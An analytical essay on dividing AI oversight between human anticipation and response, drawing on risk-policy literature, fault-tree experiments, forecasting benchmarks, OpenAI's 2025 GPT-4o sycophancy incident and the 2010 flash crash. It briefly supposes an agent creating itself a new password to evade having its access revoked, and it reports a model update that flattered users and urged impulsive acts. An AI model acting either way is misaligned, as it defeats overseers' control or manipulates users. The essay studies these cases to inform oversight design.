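# Anticipation versus response as the basis for dividing oversight between humans and AI

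## What does it mean to divide oversight between anticipation and response?

Oversight of an AI system means watching it and stepping in to prevent or limit harm. Companies, regulators and ordinary users all do some of this for software that recommends medical decisions or benefit payments, and increasingly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The law often requires oversight. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty US government policies that call for human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions. But an AI system can act faster and in more places than any staff can watch, so anyone who designs oversight has to decide where to direct people's limited attention.

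One way to separate anticipation from response is by when the work is done. Anticipation means identifying a failure before it happens and acting to prevent it or to prepare a specific defence. For example, a tester might find that an agent will obey instructions hidden in a web page and get that hole closed before release. Response means detecting, containing and recovering from a failure after it has begun. For example, an engineer might notice an agent deleting the wrong files, cut off its access and restore the files from a backup.

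Improvisation is a kind of response in which people make the plan, or substantially remake it, while carrying it out. The engineer who works through a written checklist is responding without improvising. But if step two is "revoke the agent's password" and the agent turns out to have made itself another one, the engineer has to improvise.

One proposal for overseeing AI would put human effort mainly into responding to failures rather than anticipating them. Its supporters argue that people are poor at predicting new kinds of failure and better at improvising once one occurs. This argument depends heavily on the failures being new. The proposal draws on two older literatures, one on risk policy and one on the design of cockpits and control rooms.

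### Two kinds of surprise

In *Rethinking Resilience Analytics*, Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019) asked whether large-scale data analysis can help dams, power grids and similar systems adapt to surprise. Their answer depends on a distinction from cognitive science between situational and fundamental surprises. A situational surprise is rare or unexpected but fits what people already believe about how things work, while a fundamental surprise refutes those beliefs. In their lottery example, buying a ticket and losing is a normal event, buying a ticket and winning is a situational surprise, and winning without having bought a ticket is a fundamental surprise.

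The difference matters for anticipation because advance information lets people prepare in one case and only surprises them earlier in the other. Someone who learns that a known pump will fail on Tuesday can replace it on Monday, but someone who learns that they will win a lottery they never entered is just surprised sooner. People also can't list what to watch for in the second case, because the trouble lies outside the categories they would use to make the list.

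The near-failure of Oroville Dam in California in February 2017 involved both kinds of surprise. Storms filled the reservoir, operators opened the main spillway, and cracks appeared in its concrete almost at once. This was serious, but the failure of a known component is the standard case of situational surprise. Then water began to run over the emergency spillway, which emptied onto bare hillside and had never been used in the dam's nearly fifty years of operation. Within minutes geologists saw erosion that threatened to bring the hillside down and release the reservoir. This second surprise showed that the dam did not have the working backup its managers believed it had. The incident commanders had time only to order an evacuation. The operators who stayed at the gates opened the broken main spillway to flows that nobody had tried before, which damaged it further but drew the water away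 from the hillside in time.

This case strongly supports improvisation, but it is a less clear example of fundamental surprise, because people who worked there could partly have foreseen what surprised the organisation. Eisenberg and colleagues recount that safety engineers and emergency managers had wanted to keep using the damaged main spillway because nobody had any experience of the other spillway. They had not predicted the erosion, but they distrusted the belief that it disproved. A 2014 risk analysis had also overlooked design flaws, poor maintenance and bad geology.

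The term therefore needs a strict meaning. From here on, a fundamental surprise, or "truly novel" failure, is one of a kind that nobody had conceived of when the system and its defences were designed. This definition is awkward for the proposal because it makes the claim that "people cannot predict truly novel failures" nearly true by definition. The factual questions are how many serious failures are of this kind, and how many would have been merely situational if someone had looked harder.

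Eisenberg and colleagues also argue that a statistical model can adjust to unexpected data as long as the data fit the structure its designer gave it, but that it cannot replace that structure. A person, they say, must either replace it or abandon the model and improvise. They extend this argument to even the most advanced AI. It is sound for any system that cannot revise its own assumptions. Finding out whether an AI system of late 2026 can do so requires observing its behavior rather than relying on a definition from 2019.

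### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The best-known general argument for favoring response over prediction comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He called prediction "anticipation" and response "resilience". He thought society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but that it was usually better to learn from errors and recover from them.

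Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, say that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will stop it without making matters worse. Very often nobody knows all of that. The harms that might occur also far outnumber those that have. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argued that guarding against every conceivable harm uses up the resources people would need for the one they missed, and stops them learning, since they learn mostly from trials that go wrong.

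Wildavsky also argued that the same objects bring both safety and harm, so banning something dangerous usually removes some protection too. His examples included products that companies keep off the market for fear of lawsuits and medical tests that doctors order only to avoid being sued.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, reports his rule that anticipation is preferable when people can predict the change well and also know what to do about it. If either condition fails, there should be more resilience and less anticipation. Anticipation is therefore preferable in only one of the four combinations of these conditions, though that one may cover many situations. It includes, for example, a software fault that engineers have seen a hundred times and already have a patch for.

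In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience, and warned that leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response". He suggested guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms and counting on countering the rest as they came. He made an exception for dangers from which there is no recovery, as he and Sanford Weiner had done a year earlier.

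Resilience in his sense requires people to prepare before anything goes wrong. Wildavsky and Wildavsky say it depends on large stocks of general resources, such as knowledge, wealth, communication and organisational capacity, which people can turn to problems they did not foresee. For an AI company the equivalents would be backups, spare staff, rehearsals, logs that a human can read, and perhaps an automatic pause, which halts a system when it crosses a preset limit, without diagnosing the cause. Most of the hours that go "into response" would therefore be spent before any failure but, unlike anticipation, this work doesn't require anyone to guess which failure will occur.

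Short doubted that resilience is so often the better strategy. Wildavsky had reasoned that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, so new technologies must bring more safety than danger. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that public-health monitoring, which governments set up to anticipate harm, deserves some of the credit for the improvement. He also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who gets which. The same objection applies to AI, because a developer that learns from its errors in public may well end up with a safer product while the people affected by those errors get nothing.

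Even if Wildavsky was right about everything, his argument supports more response without showing that humans should be the ones responding. He was comparing strategies for whole societies and had no reason to ask whether a person or a machine should carry them out.

### Who does what

Dividing oversight between anticipation and response is a problem of function allocation, which means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Researchers usually trace the field to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgment.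 It also listed five areas where machines did better: speed and force, repetitive work, short-term storage, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

Fitts and colleagues gave improvisation to people because a machine would attempt only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, whereas a person with a problem keeps trying different things. Their example was the telephone exchange. Automatic exchanges had broken down completely under the load of a disaster, when, in the opinion of informed people, human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues were careful not to generalise from this, and they warned, about the whole list, that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do in future.

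The proposal about AI oversight clearly descends from that list. It keeps the entry on improvisation but tends to leave out the same report's conclusion that people are poor monitors of automatic machines, and that designers should be very cautious about expecting people to take over when a machine breaks down.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticized the method of dividing work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Designers who use such lists treat a job as if they could give one part of it to a machine and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that this never happens, because automation transforms the work left to people, who then have to change their skills and routines. They would rather have designers ask how to make people and machines work well together.

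*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) retells an example from cardiac surgery. Hospitals introduced a new computerised system to monitor patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure with it, operating-room staff had to invent a set-up routine and go through it before every operation. They plugged in the cables in a set order, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, and assigned the right channels to the one window with a fixed scale, which gave them what they came to call the "normal" screen. No list of human and machine strengths would have included this task, because it did not exist before the system was introduced.

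Applied to oversight, the objection is that how well people respond to a failure depends on what they were doing before it, which in turn depends on what the machine was doing. A designer therefore cannot look up a single answer for how well people respond. Crootof and colleagues describe the legal version as a trap in which lawmakers notice that algorithms are brittle and people are flexible, put a person into the process, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both.

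Engineers may be tempted not to follow Dekker and Woods all the way, because they still have to decide whether to automate a particular job, and "make them get along" doesn't help them choose which. That may be why researchers keep returning to Fitts' list. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested it empirically in *Fitts' List Revisited*, using a physical task that a human and a robot share.

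### Three claims, and why the first does not give the third

With these pieces in hand the proposal comes apart into three claims:

1. People respond to novel failures better than they predict them.
2. People respond to novel failures better than machines do.
3. Oversight should therefore be built around human response.

The first compares people with themselves, and the second compares people with machines. Only the third is about what anyone should do. It does not follow from the first alone, because not everyone should do what they are best at. Economists have known this for two centuries, and a small invented example shows it.

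Suppose that in an hour a person can either prevent 0.2 failures through anticipation or contain 0.6 through response, while an AI system can prevent 0.4 or contain 2.4.

| Work | Person, per hour | AI, per hour | Person's rate ÷ AI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averting failures by foresight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Containing failures by response | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1/4 |

The person is three times as productive at response as at foresight, so the first claim is true here. Suppose an organisation has ten hours of the person's time and ten of the AI's. It needs to avert two failures by foresight, and more failures are already under way than the person and the AI can contain. If the person does the foresight, it takes all ten of their hours, and the AI contains 24 failures in its ten. If the AI does the foresight, it takes five hours. The AI then contains 12 failures in its other five hours and the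 person contains 6 in ten, for a total of 18. The organisation therefore contains six fewer failures when the person works on response, even though the person is better at response than at foresight.

The person should take foresight because averting one failure takes them as long as containing three, while averting one takes the AI as long as containing six. The person should take response only if the last column is higher for response than for foresight, and here it is lower.

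The first two claims don't determine whether the third is true, as changing the numbers shows. If the AI contains 1.0 failures an hour instead of 2.4, it is still better than the person at both jobs, so the second claim is false. But the person should now do response, because they are 0.6 times as good as the AI at response and only 0.5 times as good at foresight. If the AI instead averts 0.05 failures an hour and contains 0.5, the first two claims are both true, but the person should do foresight, because they are four times as good as the AI at foresight and only 1.2 times as good at response. Establishing the third claim requires all four rates, and evidence about human abilities can supply at most two of them.

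The example assumes that both kinds of work are necessary and that both human and AI hours are scarce. If the organisation didn't need foresight, the human and the AI would both respond. If AI hours were nearly unlimited, the AI could do all of both jobs, and the ratios would stop mattering. The example also counts every failure as equally bad and treats the rates as fixed, which Dekker and Woods deny. A person who never does foresight may know too little about the system to contain failures at the old rate. The arithmetic shows that an inference fails, but it shouldn't be used to decide staffing.

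### Other reasons to keep a person

A person who is slower than the AI at everything may still be worth having, partly because they can make different mistakes. Suppose an AI monitor misses one failure in ten and a human reviewer misses one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one failure in fifty gets past both. If the reviewer reads the AI's summary and so misses whatever the AI misses, one in ten still gets through and the reviewer has added nothing. As Short notes, Wildavsky held that redundancy in general works only as long as the failure of one part is independent of the failure of the others. Independent error is a reason to include people in anticipation as much as in response.

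Authority is another reason to give a person a role. Someone has to be entitled to order an evacuation or shut down a service that thousands of customers depend on, and a society may want that to be a person regardless of whether a person or an AI is faster. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in an automated process might play, including providing resilience, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and adding friction to slow the process down. Several of these roles don't require skill at improvising, and a designer who hasn't specified which role a person should fill will struggle to tell whether they are filling it.

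The third reason is accountability, the idea that someone should have to answer for harm when it occurs. Accountability can justify giving a person a job in oversight, but only if the person is able to do it. The *Harvard JOLT Digest* describes the case of an Uber automated car that killed a pedestrian. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide. The *Digest* argues that a regulator that assigns people a task they cannot reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty.

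## How well do people foresee failures before they happen?

The claim that people respond to novel failures better than they predict them depends partly on how badly they predict. "Predicting" a failure covers three jobs: thinking of it, judging how likely it is, and acting on the warning. Suppose a company's agent emails confidential files to a customer. The engineers may never have imagined that it could, or one of them may have thought of it but put the odds at one in a million, or one may have called it a serious risk and a manager shipped the agent anyway. More imagination would have helped only in the first case, and in the last, the engineer predicted the problem well but the manager ignored the warning.

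### Thinking of the failure at all

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the classic experiment on what people leave out, first published two years earlier, which asked why cars won't start. The researchers showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two of the three groups saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

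If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share into "all other problems". Mostly they didn't, and professional mechanics made the same mistake:

| Who judged the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
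| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 of every 100 failures. The students moved about 6 of those to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

Experience seems to have helped the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of it. They moved about 40% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same branches missing moved 16%. Some of this difference may be luck, since there were only 16 mechanics, and they still left more than half of the gap unnoticed. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which understates the difference in their data.

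*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a later experiment, tested whether people had forgotten the missing causes or had put them in other categories, for example by counting a dead starter as a battery problem. People generated causes and, separately, sorted causes into categories. Ambiguous categories did add to the error, but the broader problem was availability, meaning that people judge by the causes that come to mind, and the diagram affects which ones do.

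The result matters for oversight because it involves failures drivers already know about, such as flat batteries. If people overlook a flat battery because a chart omits it, then some of what looks like an inability to predict new failures is an inability to notice what a list leaves out, and a more complete list would fix that.

Safety plans in industry have similar gaps. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, measured how many hazards the planners of three British projects had identified. The best figures were about 90% on a nuclear project, 73% on a railway project, and 67% on one that combined railway and general construction. The spread suggests that planners' success depends heavily on the procedures and knowledge their industry gives them. But researchers can only calculate such percentages against a list of hazards that somebody already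 knows about, so these studies can't measure how often people miss hazards that nobody had conceived of.

A popular way to get people to think of more possible causes of failure is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised it, wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), but the experiments in that paper did not measure whether people's explanations were correct. People wrote longer explanations with more concrete events in them when they were told that the outcome was certain. Setting it in the past instead of the future made little difference.

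Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. That helps an overconfident team, but a team can lose confidence in a plan without finding the flaw that will make it fail. A premortem takes little effort and is probably worth doing, though the evidence that it uncovers real failures is limited.

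### Failures that no diligence would have caught

In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), the sociologist John Downer argues that engineers can't foresee some accidents, whatever checklist they use. He calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because a technical assumption turns out to be false, even though engineers had good reasons to believe it. No test reproduces the world exactly, so engineers must always assume that the differences between the test and the world don't matter. Sometimes they do matter, and no amount of diligence would have told the engineers which ones. Downer expects more of these accidents in highly innovative technologies, where people have less experience to check their assumptions against, and AI is surely such a technology.

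His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. The designers had expected a crack in the aircraft's skin to stop at a reinforcing strap and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks around a row of rivets joined up, and the roof tore off.

The design assumption was reasonable when Boeing made it, but by 1988 people knew a good deal about the danger. Boeing had warned airlines that the bonded joints on early 737s could separate, and US regulators had ordered inspections of some of them in 1987. Accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage. One passenger noticed a crack while boarding and didn't mention it to the crew. The argument's best example is therefore also a case in which people failed to follow up on a known problem. Engineers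 at Oroville Dam had likewise distrusted the emergency spillway before it began to erode.

Downer's argument that some false assumptions will survive every test is logically hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish what proportion of serious failures are epistemic accidents. If the proportion is one in twenty, people should keep working hard on anticipation, but if it is half, the case for shifting effort to response is much better.

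Accident records can't show what proportion of failures people foresee, because they are a biased sample. The risk analyst Epstein explains why in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, using an observation from the software engineer Herb Hecht. In well-tested software, rarely used code fails more often than frequently used code, and rare conditions cause most of the remaining failures, because testing has already removed the ordinary faults. If a system could fail in 1,000 ways and engineers foresee and fix 990 of them, the remaining ten will all come as surprises, and anyone who studies only the accidents will conclude that engineers can't foresee anything.

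What Epstein calls "unexampled" events include some that nobody had thought of and some that analysts had thought of but dismissed as too improbable. Others are combinations of familiar things that suddenly produce a startling state, as happened to the operators at Three Mile Island. Only an event nobody had thought of is clearly a fundamental surprise. Analysts who dismissed an event as too improbable made an error of estimation.

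Failures caused by combinations of rare conditions are easier to foresee than they seem. In Hecht's data, all the software that failed when three rare conditions coincided also failed, perhaps less severely, under two. Three quarters of the software that failed under two also failed under one. A tester who tried rare conditions one at a time would therefore have had some warning of many of the worst failures.

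Nuclear plants use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. Epstein thinks risk analysts have wasted much of their opportunity. He complains that their models concentrate almost entirely on known disturbances, and that the plants then train their staff for those. He still wants people to build the models, and to build them several times, because he thinks building them prepares an organisation to respond to events the models leave out. If he is right, moving people from anticipation to response could make them worse at response. He offers this as a personal opinion based on long practice and gives no measurements.

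### Judging how likely it is

People who have thought of a failure tend to be too sure of their estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside it in 20% to 50% of cases instead of 2%. In one test, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, and none did. This is a poor result for experts in their own field, although they were all judging the same embankment, so one odd feature of the clay could have misled them all.

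Forecasting contests show how much better people can do when they practise on scored questions, and that AI has caught up. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. It compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots, where a score of zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the summer score statistically indistinguishable from a tie, although four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

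A separate benchmark supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. Some questions are about economic statistics and similar data, where AI has an obvious advantage because it can quickly look up past figures. Others come from prediction markets and often need judgment about one-off events. On these, one AI system scored above the typical superforecaster for the first time. The institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it extrapolated the human results used in the comparison.

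This supports taking people off one part of anticipation, estimating probabilities. If a bot does that about as well as a professional and costs far less, a company has little reason to use scarce staff time on it.

But the contests don't test whether forecasters can think of the failure themselves. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Someone had already thought of the event, defined what would count and set a deadline. A forecaster gets no points for noticing that the organisers should have asked about something else. A fundamental surprise can't appear in such a contest, because nobody would know to write the question.

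Overseers also ask conditional questions, such as "If we give this agent access to the payroll system, will it pay someone it shouldn't?" Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

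Forecasts about AI itself have been even worse. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, during the year, but AI did solve one. The ways a system can fail depend on what it can do, so AI failures are hard to foresee when both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating what AI can do.

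Adler, a superforecaster who writes forecasting questions for a living, argued in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (2025) that leading models were bad at writing them. His publisher sells human forecasting. His argument soon became outdated. Within weeks, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) described a system that writes questions and later determines the answers. Their company, FutureSearch, used it to produce 1,499 questions about news, business and technology. The company estimates that Metaculus, by comparison, has to annul roughly 8% of its questions for ambiguity or other problems. AI can evidently write clear questions in bulk, but that doesn't show whether it would ask about the failure that matters.

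### AI as a hazard analyst

Hazard analysis comes closer to that test because the analyst has to think of the failures as well as rate them. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading language models 3,000 cases from the car industry. Under the industry's safety standard, an engineer describes how a malfunction could hurt someone in a particular driving situation. The engineer then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

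The models wrote plausible accounts of hazards but often left out facts about the situation that were critical to the danger. They were much worse at the final risk classification. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned categories. Their main rating error was misjudging controllability, which is whether a driver could rescue the situation. This is a worrying result for anyone who wants an AI system to decide where human response will be good enough.

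SAFARI uses the industry's own analyses as its reference, so it doesn't test whether people or models do better, and it isn't designed to reward a model for finding a real hazard that the engineers missed. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini apply two established safety analysis methods on their own, and found weaknesses in both models' work. Those models are now well out of date, but the SAFARI results are from September 2026.

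In practice an engineer would probably edit an AI draft rather than accept it whole. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) asks whether such a draft helps safety engineers find hazards or limits them to the AI's framing of the problem. The fault-tree experiments give some reason for pessimism. A fluent draft that omits a critical circumstance is much like a pruned tree, and the mechanics failed to notice more than half of what was missing from theirs. It would be sensible for engineers to write their own list of hazards before they see the AI's. The two lists would then be more likely to omit different hazards, and comparing them would show some of what each had missed.

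### Acting on the warning: the GPT-4o update

A warning can prevent a failure only if someone acts on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company was describing its own mistake, but the account is easier to believe because much of it is unflattering.

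OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Automated evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new model with reactions to the old one. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

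OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so nobody measured whether this update had the problem.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, the sort of combination Epstein describes. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same sort of ratings it had been trained on, and a model that flatters people should do well on such a test. The staff who talked to the model were a more independent check, which probably explains why they noticed something that the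 other tests missed.

OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' vague misgivings were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) agreed, and thought the company's biggest mistake in the affair was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI had heard the warning but given it too little weight, whereas staff at Knight Capital, a trading firm discussed in the next section, left warning messages unread.

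The decision may have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI doesn't give that figure. If they had doubts about every second update, acting on those doubts would have stopped half of all releases. The company has since accepted that it may hold back some good updates. It has committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

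OpenAI responded much faster than companies do in most product recalls. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using the product each week.

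Supporters of the response-first proposal can fairly cite this case, since people fixed within days what a series of checks had let through. But most of the fix consisted of restoring an earlier version that OpenAI already had, and only the hurried change to the system prompt looks much like improvisation. Detecting the problem also depended partly on a very large number of people using the faulty model.

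Instead of ignoring its testers or cancelling the update, the company could have delayed the release while someone worked out what felt off and wrote a test for it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, and said it planned to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else gets them.

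## What do the post-mortems of trading crashes show?

OpenAI's staff had days to notice a bad update and reverse it, but people have only minutes or seconds when trading software fails. Markets are a good source of evidence because people have supervised fast automatic systems there for decades. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators can often work out what stopped a failure and when.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

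On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, with no news to explain either movement. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint account of this "flash crash" that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of that account and adds a study of more than 15,000 trading accounts.

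The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, so it used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the algorithm to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

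The timeline below combines Kirilenko and colleagues' account with *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the joint report by the trade publication FOW.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| Early afternoon | Waiting orders to buy are down to about $2.65 billion, from $6 billion in the morning |
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
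| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy are down to $58 million, and an automatic pause stops trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
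| 2:51 | The algorithm stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the fall |

Selling 9% of recent volume normally keeps a big seller from swamping the market. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, for example, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. The rule fails when volume rises without new buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were raising the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, so the algorithm sold faster. At 100,000 contracts a minute, it would try to sell 9,000, whether or not anybody wanted to keep them.

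The same fund manager had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. It carried out that sale partly by hand over five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6. A person choosing when to sell on May 6 would probably have slowed down as the price dropped. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because May 6 was already a bad day in the markets before the sale began.

Kirilenko and colleagues show why the usual middlemen couldn't absorb so large a sale. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little at a time, and classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. On the four days they studied, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling.

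Kirilenko and colleagues also measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. During the fall, this relationship changed for the Market Makers, but there was little sign of a change for the High Frequency Traders. The study sorted accounts by their trading patterns, and many of the slower ones may have used computers too, so this difference does not show that people adapted while machines did not. In a 2014 version of the paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else.

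### What the five-second pause did

Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, triggered the pause at 2:45:28. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The software halts trading when the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price more than six index points, which was then roughly half a percent. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody can buy or sell. An auction then sets a new starting price, as it does at the start of each trading day.

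The exchange had built this mechanism well before the crash. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) notes that the mechanism had halted the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008. Its designers had anticipated cascading stop-loss orders, a symptom that many different causes could produce, so they did not have to foresee a mutual fund with a volume-based algorithm or high-frequency traders whose activity would speed that algorithm up.

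The pause also did not remove the original cause of the crash. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in under six minutes afterwards, but the price rose during those sales because buyers had come back.

Most of the buying after the five-second halt probably came from programs and plans that traders already had in place, rather than from human improvisation. Five seconds is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to find out why a market has fallen. Some people may have watched the fall for several minutes and used the halt to step in, but the trading records only identify accounts and don't show whether a person or a program made each decision.

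The pause may not fully explain the recovery either. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, examined order data recorded to the millisecond. They found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived increasingly late from about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may therefore have withdrawn because they couldn't trust their data, and returned when they could.

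Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and acknowledge that the feed may have needed the halt to recover. The halt came first and the price turned within seconds of it, so the halt remains the more likely explanation for the turn, though nobody can test this by rerunning the afternoon without it.

An official advisory committee later said that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee was right about major news. Buyers could return quickly on May 6 because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling. If a European government had defaulted that afternoon, as some investors feared, the halt might only have delayed the fall.

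### Traders decide whether to carry on

As the E-mini recovered, a second crisis began in the shares of individual companies, and people had a larger role in this one. The sudden price movements triggered automatic pauses that some trading firms had built into their own systems, and traders then had to decide whether to resume trading.

According to FOW's summary, they asked whether the prices were real or a data error, how much their firms had already gained or lost, and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them holding one side of a deal. Several suspected a fundamental surprise, fearing a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about and that their strategies weren't designed to handle.

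Some firms carried on, while others offered worse prices to cover the extra risk, reduced the amount they were willing to trade, or stopped altogether. Some switched to trading by hand, but could manage only a few securities that way.

Holding back was sensible for any single firm, but it left the market as a whole without buyers. Aldrich and colleagues cite Accenture, a consulting company whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Prices like one cent were placeholders from market makers who had to quote prices continuously and met that duty with absurd quotes at which they never expected to trade.

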